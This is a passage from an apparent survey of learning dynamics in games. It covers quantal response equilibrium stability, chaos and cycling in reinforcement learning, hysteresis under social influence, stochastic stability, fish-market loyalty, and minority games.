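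Each round multiplies a small deviation in the attraction by 1 − μ + μκ. When κ is negative, the deviation dies out only if this number is above −1, which means

κ > 1 − 2/μ

κ must be above −1 when μ = 1, but only above −9 when μ = 0.2, so a slope of −8 narrowly meets the condition in the second case. The table shows what happens if 51% buy in the first round.

| Round | μ = 1 | μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
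| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 42% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 93% | 50.6% |
| 4 | Almost nobody | 49.5% |
| 5 | Almost everybody | 50.4% |

The fast learners keep alternating between a full bar and an empty one. These swings continue without chance errors, unlike noise-driven cycles. On average half the population buys, exactly as in the QRE, but people lose 2 in every full round and gain nothing in the empty ones, whereas in the QRE they would break even.

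### Forgetting prevents chaos but not cycling

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2023), in *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, work out what happens once the QRE is unstable. In their model, a large population of drivers chooses between two roads every day, and the cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road and b the share in the Nash equilibrium. The log-odds of choosing the first road, ln(x/(1 − x)), change according to

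new log-odds = (1 − σ) × old log-odds − R(x − b)

where σ is the rate of forgetting and R is how strongly drivers react to the latest costs. The bar example follows the same equation, with σ = μ, b = δ/|j| and R = βμ|j|.

If the QRE is stable against small deviations, drivers reach it from any starting point at which both roads have some traffic. But for every b there is a value of R above which the QRE is unstable. For large enough R, drivers almost always end up alternating between two states, like the fast learners above, if b is between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and their behaviour is chaotic if b is outside this range.

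| Rate of forgetting σ | Nash shares b for which strong reactions lead to alternation |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.25 | 43% to 57% |
| 0.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 1 | All |

For example, if 40% of drivers use the first road in the Nash equilibrium, strong reactions lead to chaos when σ = 0.25 and to alternation when σ = 0.5.

"Chaotic" here means that there are uncountably many starting points for which any two of the resulting paths come arbitrarily close together and move apart again, infinitely often. Bielawski and colleagues prove this by finding a path that repeats every three days, which is known to imply this kind of chaos. The proof does not show whether a typical starting point leads to an irregular path, and in their simulations some parameter values produced stable cycles of three or more days.

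Forgetting makes the swings more regular, but as σ rises, the QRE becomes unstable and the swings start at a lower value of R. This is consistent with the earlier theorem that smooth Q-learning converges in potential games, which include the two-road game, because the theorem applies to the average motion, in which attractions change in infinitely small steps and cannot overshoot.

People who learn at different speeds can also fail to settle. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two groups of equal size, one learning three times as fast as the other. They settle when both rates are low, but their behaviour becomes unstable or chaotic if both rates rise in proportion.

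### When longer memory helps

*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) classifies how experience-weighted attraction learners can behave in games with two players and two options each.

| Type of game | Nash equilibria | What learners can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and anticoordination | Two pure, one mixed | Settle at a pure equilibrium, in some cases only the better one |
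| Cyclic, such as matching pennies | One mixed | Settle, cycle or behave chaotically |
| Dominance-solvable, such as the prisoner's dilemma | One pure | Settle there, or at mutual cooperation if they ignore forgone payoffs |

In cyclic games, a longer memory can help learners settle or keep them from settling, depending on how they combine old and new payoffs. Under the buying model's averaging rule, a longer memory means less weight on the newest payoff. In the lopsided matching pennies game at β = 2, for example, players who respond to each other's exact probabilities cycle forever with μ = 1 but settle with μ = 0.5.

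Other learners add each new payoff in full to a running total, so a longer memory doesn't reduce the weight on new payoffs. If the same two players use the logit rule to turn these totals into choices, with a precision of 0.2, and forget nothing, their swings around the equilibrium grow. If they forget 1% of the total each round, they can settle, because old payoffs fade before they push either player too far towards one option. Pangallo and colleagues find the boundary between these two effects. It depends on how quickly a player's accumulated experience grows compared with their attractions.

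### Rock-paper-scissors and larger games

*Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (2002), by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, gave an early demonstration of chaos in learning. It studied two rock-paper-scissors players who gradually adjust how often they choose each option. In the ordinary game, players who forget nothing circle the Nash equilibrium. If ties slightly favour one player, the game is still zero-sum, but some of the players' paths become chaotic, as *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) recounts. When the game is not zero-sum, Sato and colleagues found paths that are chaotic only for a time.

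In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield add forgetting at a rate α. The average motion then has the same form as smooth Q-learning. Its resting points are logit QREs with precision β/α, where β is how strongly choices respond to accumulated payoffs.

Cycles and chaos can persist despite some forgetting when the players' interests only partly conflict. In a zero-sum game, however, any positive α makes this average motion converge to the QRE, as the earlier results for zero-sum networks imply.

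Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, found the same in much larger games. They gave two players 50 options each and drew the payoffs at random, varying the correlation between the two players' payoffs. Players turned running totals into choice probabilities with β = 0.01 and responded to each other's exact probabilities. Play usually settled when the game was nearly zero-sum and memory was short. It usually cycled or became chaotic when payoffs were uncorrelated and memory was long. Galla and Farmer could not explain why the most complicated chaos occurred with long memory and a correlation of about −0.6.

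Galla and Farmer argue that it matters how complex the chaos is, not only whether it occurs. An observant player can learn to predict a simple cycle and exploit it, which would probably end it. When dozens of quantities vary independently, no realistic amount of past data is enough to predict what comes next. They therefore conjecture that no method can learn some games. They also suggest that real players may be close to the chaotic range, but the experimental estimates behind this come mostly from games with few options.

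*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) shows that in random games with many options, the range of parameters for which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. In the paper's 2016 preprint, learning was less likely to settle on a single outcome when β/α was high. At high β/α, competitive games led to cycles or chaos, while cooperative games had many resting points.

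### A limit on precision

In *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, Olivier Compte assumes that precision rises with experience and uses instability to predict where the rise stops. He starts at β = 0 and raises β in small steps. At each step, everyone repeatedly replaces their choice probabilities with their logit response to the others' current probabilities. If these responses settle at a stable QRE, β rises again. The highest β at which they settle is the limit precision, β*, and the QRE at β* is the limit QRE.

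The reasoning is that people can learn which options have the highest payoffs only if others behave fairly steadily. If higher precision makes behaviour unsteady, past payoffs become a worse guide to future ones, and people's estimates become less accurate again. Compte does not model this fall in precision, so it is an assumption that β would settle at the limit instead of swinging around it.

In the bar example, κ = −β, so the limit precision is 1. In the lopsided matching pennies game, the limit is about 1.5. At that precision, the quantal response equilibrium is 73% Up and 33% Left, compared with 50% and 20% in the Nash equilibrium. Above the limit, each full round of responses is larger than the deviation that caused it.

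Compte proves that, apart from exceptional cases, every game without a pure equilibrium has a finite limit. Players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent, so a small change in others' behaviour creates proportional payoff differences, which the logit rule multiplies by β. If β is high enough, players will overreact.

A game with a pure equilibrium can also have a finite limit. The following table gives either player's payoff in one of Compte's examples.

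| Own choice | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 | Other chooses 3 | Other chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players always choose 4. But precision stops rising at about 2.5, when they choose 4 only 36% of the time. As 4 becomes more common, option 1 becomes attractive because it earns almost as much against 4 as 4 itself does. Option 2 then does well against 1, option 3 does well against 2, and option 4 does well against 3. At a precision of β = 100, players who already chose 4 would keep choosing it, but players whose precision rises gradually never reach that level.

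Changing the units of payoff changes β* but not the choice probabilities, so the limit QRE has no precision parameter for researchers to fit to the data. This partly answers the complaint that QRE is too flexible. But the limit QRE also implies that people's precision should differ between games, and even between versions of the same game. Estimating one β for several treatments, which seemed the stricter test of QRE, could therefore wrongly reject the theory because precision differs between the treatments.

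### How well the limit fits three games

Compte applies the method to three games in which Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour poorly. In his version of the centipede game, two players each choose an exit time from 1 to 100. The earlier exit time sets the size of the prize, and the player who exits first gets the larger share. Each player wants to exit just before the other, so in Nash equilibrium both exit almost immediately.

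If the larger share is 70%, the limit precision is 0.3 and the most common exit time is 42. When the precision β is higher, players cycle. At β = 10, the best exit time falls from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60. Early exits leave so little to divide that the options differ only slightly in payoff. Logit players therefore often choose late exits, which makes waiting worthwhile again. Players settle again only at about β = 30, with a best exit time of 3. Raising the first player's share to 80% makes leaving early more attractive but lowers the limit precision to 0.23, so behaviour changes less than it would with a fixed β.

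Compte compares the theory with two centipede experiments in which the prize grows exponentially. The limit QRE has about the right spread of exit times, but people left earlier than it predicts. QREs with higher precision match the most common exit time, but they are unstable and predict too little variation.

The early exits are a problem for other versions of QRE too. In McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move experiment, first movers who never left would have earned 510 on average, given how second movers behaved. Leaving at the last opportunity would have earned 379, but 63% did this and only 25% stayed to the end. Any regular QRE would predict that more first movers would stay to the end than leave at the last opportunity. This suggests that people had incorrect beliefs about when others would leave, not just that they responded noisily to correct ones.

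In Compte's version of the traveler's dilemma, players claim between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty. With moderate bonuses and penalties, the limit QRE contains almost no claims near 180, the Nash equilibrium prediction. Larger bonuses and penalties lower both the claims and the limit precision. For example, if the bonus and penalty rise from 5 to 9 but players keep the limit precision for 5, the best claim cycles from 283 down to 180 and back.

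In the 11–20 game, each player requests an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. The Nash equilibrium puts half of requests at 15 or 16 and 45% from 17 to 19. The limit QRE puts about 70% from 17 to 19, which is closer to what people do, although its average request is higher than in the original experiment.

Compte considers the predictions broadly consistent with the data, except in one variant of the 11–20 game, where more people request 20 than predicted. Adding a group of naive players who always request 20 gives a good fit, but a researcher can adjust the size of that group.

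### How much depends on fast adjustment

Compte acknowledges that letting everyone adjust fully at every step is controversial. One defence is that people on both sides may adjust at about the same time. The other is that with slow enough adjustment, many games would converge to Nash equilibrium, and the method could no longer distinguish easy games from hard ones. That makes fast adjustment a useful assumption, but it isn't evidence that people adjust fast.

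The assumption matters a lot in the lopsided matching pennies game. If players move only a tenth of the way towards their logit response at each step, the limit precision rises from 1.5 to about 6.9. The prediction becomes 59% Up and 21% Left, much closer to the Nash equilibrium. In the centipede game, Compte finds that the same slower adjustment leads to earlier exits, but the comparisons between versions still hold. Predictions about which version of a game leads to earlier exits or lower claims are therefore probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

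Staggering players' choices can prevent cycling in some games but not in others. If only a random fifth of the bar's customers reconsider in each round and the rest repeat their last choice, the population settles even with β = 8, because it adjusts more slowly as a whole. But if the two matching pennies players take strict turns and adjust fully each time, their limit precision is still about 1.5.

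Compte also considers players who aim for one claim but sometimes make a nearby one by accident. These random slips raise the limit precision, but they hardly change the final distribution of claims unless the slips are very large.

Some evidence suggests that people can cycle. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, found that groups fell into stable cycles in a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards players for being exactly one step ahead of others. They attribute the cycles to people reasoning about what others would do next, so the cycles don't show that people overreact to past payoffs in the way these learning models assume.

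### More noise and fewer connections

Researchers who study computer learners have looked for conditions that prevent cycling. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, consider players who interact only with their neighbours in a network. They prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a unique QRE if

1/β > ½ × S × n

where n is the largest number of neighbours that any player has. S measures how far the players' payoffs are from zero-sum, and is zero if every pair plays a zero-sum game. The total number of players does not appear in the condition.

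One example is the Shapley game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors with S = 2. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, any β below 0.5 guarantees convergence however many players there are. If 15 players all interact with one another, the condition requires β below about 0.07. In simulations, the noise needed for convergence stayed the same as rings grew, but rose in proportion to the number of players when everyone was connected.

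Hussain and Belardinelli (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, likewise find that stability in random competitive games depends on how connected the players are, not on how many there are. These results limit where the pessimistic finding for games with many players applies, since that finding is based on the assumption that each player's payoff depends on everyone else's choices.

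But convergence can require a lot of noise. At β = 0.5, someone choosing between two options whose payoffs differ by 1 picks the better one only 62% of the time. The theorem also assumes continuous adjustment, so it doesn't rule out overshooting by learners who take large steps. And some kinds of mistakes make learning less stable. *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty, 2023) finds that mistakes can turn chaos into a Nash outcome, but that learning with mistakes can also produce cycles and chaos.

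Hussain and colleagues measure how much a player gives up by being noisy. At a QRE, the gain from switching to the best option is

(1/β) × (ln(largest choice probability) + entropy)

In the earlier example where 13.4% of people buy at β = 2, this loss is ½ × (−0.144 + 0.394) = 0.125 per round. Hussain and colleagues' method for reducing it is similar to Compte's. A central controller starts from a noise level that guarantees convergence, then gradually lowers the noise of whichever player has the most to gain from switching. When learning stops converging, the controller goes back to the last stable QRE. They tested this on 500 random games with 15 players on a ring, and their results suggest that it can bring learners close to a Nash equilibrium without losing stability.

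## Outcomes when each person's choice encourages others

In the crowded bar, fast learners overshoot because a full room puts people off. When j is positive, a busy round attracts more buyers, so nothing pushes a population of identical learners to swing back and forth, though it can settle at very different outcomes. Guo (2023), in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games*, finds that when people gain by matching their neighbours in a network, their long-run behaviour also generally settles and cannot cycle or become chaotic.

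The sign-rule simulations showed that starting beliefs can determine whether many or few people buy. Noise in people's choices can remove this dependence, but only if there is enough of it.

### When there are several equilibria

If everyone in a large population has the same taste and uses the logit rule, the fraction of buyers in a QRE satisfies, as before,

η = 1/(1 + exp(−β(δ + jη)))

The right-hand side rises with η, and its slope is the feedback slope κ = βjη(1 − η). Since η(1 − η) is at most ¼, the slope never exceeds βj/4. To cross the diagonal more than once, the curve must be steeper than the diagonal somewhere, so there can be several equilibria only if

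βj > 4

Even then, there are several equilibria only for a range of values of δ. That range always includes δ = −j/2, where buying breaks even if exactly half the population buys.

When j = 4 and δ = −2, the only equilibrium at β = 0.5 (βj = 2) has half the population buying. At β = 2 (βj = 8), this is still an equilibrium, but the feedback slope there is 2, so a small deviation doubles each round if people respond only to the last round. The stable equilibria have about 2% and 98% buying. These are close to the outcomes for identical people who follow the sign rule, who would all stay out or all buy. The greater noise at β = 0.5 replaces those two outcomes with a single equilibrium in which half buy.

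*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) developed the general model, in which several self-consistent averages exist once social influence exceeds a threshold. Blume and Durlauf point out in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* that its simplest version is identical to a standard physical model of magnetism. Atoms that tend to align with one another correspond to people who want to conform, and temperature corresponds to 1/β. The material becomes magnetic below a critical temperature, just as a population with high enough precision tips towards one option even if nobody privately prefers either.

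### Hysteresis

If the price rises and later returns to its old level, the number of buyers may not recover. In the next table, j = 4 and β = 2 as before, and the price changes slowly enough that the population stays at a stable equilibrium as long as one exists nearby. A higher price means a lower δ.

| δ | Buyers while the price rises | Buyers while the price falls |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 99% | 99% |
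| −1.6 | 99% | 6% |
| −2.0 | 98% | 2% |
| −2.4 | 94% | 0.9% |
| −2.6 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

As the price rises, demand declines gently until δ reaches −2.53. At that point 85% of people are still buying, but this high-demand equilibrium disappears and nearly all of them stop. Undoing the last small price rise does not bring them back, because buying alone now loses money. The price has to fall until δ is −1.47 before demand recovers. This dependence on the path of prices is called hysteresis.

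Fernández del Río, Korutcheva and de la Rubia (2012), in *Interdependent binary choices under social influence*, describe the outdated state as a collectively reinforced choice that persists after conditions shift to favour the other option. Gordon and colleagues mention Gary Becker's suggestion that several equilibria could explain why some sellers, such as popular restaurants, put up with persistent excess demand instead of charging more. In the table, a seller at δ = −2.4 who raised the price by 0.2 would lose almost every customer.

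### Noise or fixed differences in taste

All of this could also happen without noise. As the earlier comparison with the sign rule showed, people with fixed tastes can obey the same equation for η as identical logit choosers, provided that the share of people with a taste above z is 1/(1 + exp(βz)), a logistic distribution. The equilibria, jumps and hysteresis are then the same, but β measures how similar people are. The standard deviation of tastes is about 1.8/β, so βj > 4 means that social influence must exceed about 2.2 standard deviations of taste. Gordon and colleagues show that other single-peaked distributions of tastes also have a critical strength of social influence, above which two stable outcomes can exist at the same price.

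Individual behaviour still differs between the two populations. In the equilibrium with 2% buying, the same few enthusiasts in the fixed-taste population buy every round, while everyone in the noisy population buys about once in 47 rounds. In the equilibrium with 98% buying, each noisy chooser who stays out by mistake misses a payoff of about 1.9, while nobody in the fixed-taste population would gain by switching.

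Gordon and colleagues argue that when people influence one another, one person who draws a fresh taste for every choice is generally not equivalent to an experimenter who draws people at random from a varied population. Each person's payoffs then change over time with other people's decisions, so the average for one person over time need not match the average for the population at one moment. They quote Daniel McFadden's argument that the two cases are formally equivalent, and economists sometimes treat the distinction as harmless.

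Real populations probably have both noise and lasting differences, and the two together can create more equilibria than either alone. Blume and Durlauf consider a population in which half the people privately favour one option and half favour the other. A version of their example in the buying model has j = 6, δ = −3, β = 4 and tastes of +2 and −2. In its three stable equilibria, about 1%, 50% and 99% of people buy. In the middle one, the buyers are those who favour buying. With n different tastes, there can be up to 2n + 1 equilibria, including unstable ones.

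### Which equilibrium lasts longest

A finite noisy population can eventually leave any equilibrium, whereas people with fixed tastes who follow the sign rule may stay at one forever. One can therefore ask where a noisy population spends most of its time. *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (Blume, 1993) studies people who reconsider their choices one at a time, at random moments, and apply the logit rule to what others are currently doing.

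Compare two states that differ only in whether one particular person buys, and let s be that person's payoff from buying. When this person reconsiders, they choose to buy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βs)) and to stay out with probability 1/(1 + exp(βs)). The first probability is exp(βs) times the second. Moves between the two states therefore balance if the state with the purchase is exp(βs) times as common as the state without it. Since s is also the difference in potential between the two states, every pair of states balances if

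probability of a state ∝ exp(β × potential)

In the earlier group of three buyers, with δ = −1, j = 2 and β = 4, the potential is 0 when nobody or everybody buys and −1 otherwise. The formula implies that 95% of the time either all three people buy or none do, even though on average half of them buy.

In a population of N people, the potential is zero if nobody buys and N(δ + j/2) if everybody does. As precision rises, the population spends nearly all its time in the state with the higher potential, which game theorists call stochastically stable. With j = 4 and δ = −1.9, everybody buys in that state. At β = 2, a group of 20 has a majority buying about 98% of the time.

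If nobody buys at first, the group of 20 needs about 2,000 rounds before nearly everyone buys, where a round is the time in which each person reconsiders once on average. A population of 100 needs hundreds of billions of rounds, for the reasons discussed under escape times. Blume and Durlauf show that over any fixed period, a large enough population follows its average motion, whose resting points are the equilibria of Brock and Durlauf's model. For most large populations, starting conditions are therefore a better guide to the outcome than stochastic stability.

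The long-run state is also not necessarily the better one. With δ = −2.4, everyone would gain 1.6 a round if they all bought, but the potential is higher when nobody buys. The logit dynamics favour the option that does better when half the population chooses each, which game theorists call the risk-dominant option. In this example that option is not buying, because buying is worthwhile only if more than half the population buys.

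Guo finds that attraction learners with low precision or fast forgetting end up favouring the risk-dominant option whatever they believed at first. For more precise learners with longer memories, initial attractions can decide the outcome. The buying model behaves similarly. With δ = −2.4, the only equilibrium at β = 0.9 has 18% buying, while at β = 2 the population can stay at either 0.9% or 94%. Guo also cites work in which people who copy whoever is doing best can end up at the equilibrium that is best for everyone, so the decision rule can change which outcome is reached.

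Blume and Durlauf show that the simple formula allows people to have different tastes, but in general it fails if they give different weights to other people's choices. It also requires people to reconsider one at a time, because the stationary distribution is different if everyone chooses at once.

### When the type of error matters

Blume notes in *How Noise Matters* that arguments of this kind usually leave the source of the noise unexplained, so they succeed only if the result does not depend much on that source. The buying model meets this condition, at least when noise is very small. Blume and Durlauf report that uniform and logit errors then select the same equilibrium, as does any rule under which a mistake of a given size is equally likely in both directions.

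This is because the payoff is linear in η. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) gives a comparison that also covers other payoffs. It uses the rate at which the chance of a mistake shrinks as noise falls. For a mistake that loses d, this rate is 1 under uniform errors, d under logit errors and d²/4 under probit errors. Adding up the rates for the mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium shows how hard it is to leave.

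Suppose joining a messaging service leaves each user 4 units worse off than not joining if fewer than 40% of people join, and 1 unit better off if more do. If nobody uses the service, 40% of the population must join by mistake before joining becomes the better choice, whereas if everybody uses it, 60% must leave by mistake before leaving does.

| Type of error | Difficulty of leaving "nobody joins" | Difficulty of leaving "everybody joins" | Long-run state |
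|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Everybody joins |
| Logit | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | Nobody joins |
| Probit | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | Nobody joins |

Under uniform errors, how easily a population moves between outcomes depends only on the number of mistakes required. Under the other rules, people rarely join early because that mistake greatly reduces their payoff, so a population can lose the service much more easily than it can gain it.

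Sandholm proves that all the rules agree if one option is stochastically dominant, meaning that for every a ≥ 0, it is ahead by at least a in more states of the population than its rival is. Joining is not stochastically dominant because it is ahead in 60% of states but never by more than 1. Sandholm also resolves a separate worry about these predictions by showing that they are the same whether noise vanishes first or the population becomes large first.

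Payoffs may also change long before the population reaches its long-run state, sometimes because of what people do. For example, mask-wearing slows an epidemic, which reduces the reason to wear a mask. Collins, Xu and Brown (2022), in *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments*, compare such games with a reference game whose payoffs stay fixed. Suppose past behaviour can only make an option more attractive than it is in the reference game. Then if everyone choosing that option is stochastically stable in the reference game, it is also stochastically stable in the changing game.

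### Loyalty in the Marseille fish market

People can also become locked into a choice without influencing one another. Weisbuch, Kirman and Herreiner (1997), in *Market Organisation and Trading Relationships*, model buyers at a wholesale market who visit one seller a day. Each buyer keeps a score for each seller. Every day all scores shrink by a fraction γ, and then the buyer adds that day's profit to the score of the seller they visited. The buyer applies the logit rule to these scores to choose a seller.

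Suppose there are two sellers and a visit to either yields the same profit π. If the buyer visits the first seller with probability p, the scores settle on average at πp/γ and π(1 − p)/γ. The attraction to the first seller is the difference,

a = (π/γ)(2p − 1)

and the logit rule then requires

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(βπ/γ)(2p − 1)))

This is the equation for the fraction of buyers with j = 2π/γ and δ = −π/γ. The buyer's own past visits take the place of the crowd. The condition βj > 4 becomes

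βπ/γ > 2

The buyer divides their visits evenly below this threshold. Above it, the even split is unstable and the buyer becomes loyal to one of the sellers at random. If π = 1 and γ = 0.2, the threshold is β = 0.4. The buyer then makes 86% of their visits to the favourite seller at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.8.

In a QRE the two sellers would each get half the visits at any precision, because they are equally good. The loyal buyer doesn't split visits equally because an unvisited seller's score fades to zero, as if that seller had offered nothing. If buyers left that score unchanged, as in the model of Cominetti and colleagues, they would come to value both sellers at π and visit them equally often. Loyalty here comes from the learning rule and sufficiently precise choice combined.

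With m equally good sellers, the even split becomes unstable when βπ/γ exceeds m. These results all ignore random fluctuations, which is reasonable when the forgetting rate γ is small. With faster forgetting, a loyal buyer might sometimes drift to another seller and become loyal there.

Weisbuch and colleagues also explain why buyers might not follow the sign rule, which is to always visit the seller with the highest score. A seller could offer such a captive customer worse and worse deals until the customer's profit became negative. Occasionally trying other sellers protects buyers against this.

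Their data come from the wholesale fish market in Marseille, where sellers do not post prices. According to *Empirical Evidence*, the records cover 237,162 transactions between more than 700 buyers and more than 40 sellers from January 1988 to June 1991. Weisbuch and colleagues report that some buyers are loyal while others keep shopping around, as the model predicts.

Loyalty alone would be weak evidence for the model, since buyers might return to a seller who suits them better or gives them credit. The sharp division between loyal buyers and the rest is stronger evidence. In the model, behaviour changes so quickly near the threshold that few buyers fall in between, even if their memory, precision and profits vary smoothly. But fixed differences between buyers could also produce two groups, so the data do not establish that this kind of learning is the cause.

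How a market operates seems to affect buyers' loyalty. Gallegati, Giulioni and colleagues (2010), in *What's that got to do with the price of fish?*, studied the fish market in Ancona, which runs three simultaneous auctions in which the price falls until somebody buys. Relationships between buyers and sellers mattered less than in Marseille, but buyers still showed significant loyalty, so it can develop without bargaining in person.

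The simple model also keeps each seller's offer constant. Kirman and Vriend (2001), in *Evolving Market Structure*, simulated the Marseille market with sellers who decide how much to supply, what to charge and how to treat loyal customers. Ellouze and Fernandez (2024), in *Dynamics of buyer populations in fresh product markets*, use a more abstract model in which sellers become less accommodating when they have more customers than average and more accommodating when they have fewer. This can make customers move back and forth between sellers, but the number of customers each seller has almost always settles if sellers' reactions are limited enough.

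### Traders who split between two markets

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both submit prices, and the market sets a price at which they trade. Alorić, Sollich and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of Cooperative Long-term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets*, simulated traders who can buy or sell at either of two such markets. Each trader has an attraction to each of the four options. Attractions to options they do not choose fade towards zero, as in the fish market. All traders start out identical.

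With a forgetting rate of 0.1 and β = 3.45, the traders stay in one group without strong preferences. At β = 7.14, they split into four groups, each loyal to one option. One market's prices favour buyers and the other's favour sellers, so two groups get good prices and the other two get worse ones.

The groups depend on each other. If everybody went where prices favoured them, one market would have only buyers and the other only sellers, and nobody could trade. Traders who accept worse prices are in the minority at their market, so they always find a partner when their order is valid. Alorić and colleagues call this behaviour cooperative, although the traders are only repeating what has worked for them. The split population earns more on average than the unsplit one.

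This kind of split can also occur without fading attractions. Nicole and Sollich (2018), in *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning*, study a version in which each trader has a fixed probability of buying and learns only which market to use. They say that traders develop different preferences partly because they don't find out what the other market would have paid. But separate groups also exist in some Nash equilibria of the game, where traders do have this information.

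That is possible because payoffs depend only on the ratio of buyers to sellers at each market. Suppose the ratios make both markets equally attractive to a class of traders, and half of their visits go to each market. Each trader could choose a market at random on every visit, or half the traders could always use one market and half the other. The ratios and payoffs would be the same in both cases, so both patterns are Nash equilibria. As with noise and fixed tastes, we can't tell from the average what individuals do.

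Nicole and Sollich find that learning can narrow the set of possible outcomes. Which pattern appears depends on how one takes the joint limit of long memory, high precision and full information about forgone payoffs. The possible results include populations in which everyone randomizes in the same way, everyone is loyal, or, more surprisingly, some traders are loyal and others randomize.

### Temporary experimentation can have lasting effects

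People's precision may change over time, for example if they experiment more for a while. When there are several equilibria, even a temporary change can move a population permanently to a different one. The table shows two populations with j = 4 as β falls slowly from 2 and later returns to 2.

| | δ = −1.9, few buyers at first | δ = −2.4, many buyers at first |
|---|---|---|
| At β = 2 | 3% | 94% |
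| Just before the jump | 29%, at β = 1.21 | 82%, at β = 1.72 |
| Just after the jump | 87% | 2% |
| Back at β = 2 | 98% | 0.9% |

The first population's average payoff rises from slightly below zero to about 2 a round. The second population loses an average payoff of about 1.3 after a fairly small increase in noise.

In both cases experimentation moves the population towards the risk-dominant option, because the only equilibrium that remains when choices are noisy enough lies there. Experimentation therefore helps people stuck in the worse outcome if everyone buying is both better for all and risk-dominant, which here requires δ above −2. If δ is between −2.53 and −2, experimentation can only move people away from the better outcome.

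Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, for any number M, there are potential games in which a period of exploration eventually makes everyone at least M times better off than they would have been without it, and others in which it makes everyone at least M times worse off. The final precision is not enough to predict the outcome, since both populations in the table end with the β they started with. Leonardos and Piliouras argue that the shape of the set of QREs can show in advance whether exploration will help in a given game. But this requires knowing the payoffs, and people who are experimenting to learn about their options usually don't know them.

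## Outcomes when people want to avoid the crowd

Whereas people who like a crowd can do well by all choosing the same option, people who want to avoid one need to split up. No option is always good for them, because any option gets worse as more people choose it. This also makes it harder for them to learn from experience. If everybody learns at once that an option is uncrowded, they all choose it in the next round and it becomes crowded.

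Researchers mostly study crowd avoidance with two games. In the minority game, an odd number of people each choose one of two sides, such as two roads, and those on the less crowded side win. Moro's *The Minority Game* traces it to Brian Arthur's problem about a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full.

In the market entry game, N people decide whether to enter a market with capacity c. Staying out pays a fixed amount v. Entering pays

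v + r(c − m)

where m is the number of entrants and r is how much each additional entrant costs the others. This is the buying model with x = 0, δ = rc and j = −rN. As Kets (2007) notes in *The minority game*, the entry game has a safe option but the minority game does not.

### Why identical responses defeat themselves

The imbalance in the minority game is the difference in numbers between the two sides. In a common version, everyone on the smaller side gains the imbalance and everyone on the larger side loses it. If 101 people split 60 to 41, then 41 people gain 19 each and 60 people lose 19 each, so the group loses 361 overall, which is 19 squared. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, show that the group's loss always equals the squared imbalance. The long-run average of the squared imbalance is called the volatility.

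| How 101 people choose | Average squared imbalance |
|---|---|
| Everyone picks the same side | 10,201 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 101 |
| 50 favour one side, 51 favour the other, and each picks their favourite 90% of the time | 37 |
| 50 always pick one side and 51 the other | 1 |

If all 101 people follow the same score and use the sign rule, they always choose the same side and all lose. They keep switching sides together, like the fast learners in the crowded bar.

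Noise can reduce this damage, but only to a point. Suppose everyone picks the first side with the same probability p and the choices are independent. The average squared imbalance is then

101 + 10,100 × (2p − 1)²

If p = 60%, this is already 505, and it is never below 101. People who all have the same tendencies cannot do better than if they tossed coins, however noisy they are. To do better, some must lean towards one side and some towards the other.

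### The thermal minority game

In the original minority game, which Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced in 1997, people differ in their rules of thumb. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last few rounds. Each person has at least two rules, drawn at random, that assign a side to every possible history of recent wins. They keep a running score of how well each rule would have done and always follow the one with the highest score.

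Kets explains that people do well when each rule has about as many followers as its opposite, because their choices then cancel out. Drivers in one route-choice experiment behaved somewhat like this. Some changed roads after a traffic jam, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to change.

Whether the tables are different enough depends on α, the number of possible histories divided by the number of people. When each person has two tables, the critical value of α is about 0.34. With 101 people, a memory of five rounds gives 32 possible histories, so α is just below the critical value. A memory of six rounds gives 64, so α is well above it.

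When α is far below the critical value, many people have similar tables and switch tables at the same time. Volatility is then much higher than if people chose by coin toss, and a side that wins after a given history tends to lose the next time that history occurs. Above the critical value, volatility is lower than with coin tosses, but it approaches that level as α becomes very large.

In *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999) added noise to this game. Their players use the logit rule to choose between strategies, with a temperature T = 1/β, so T = 0 means no noise, as in the original game. Their model also replaces past results with random signals that everyone sees, and lets players buy or sell variable amounts.

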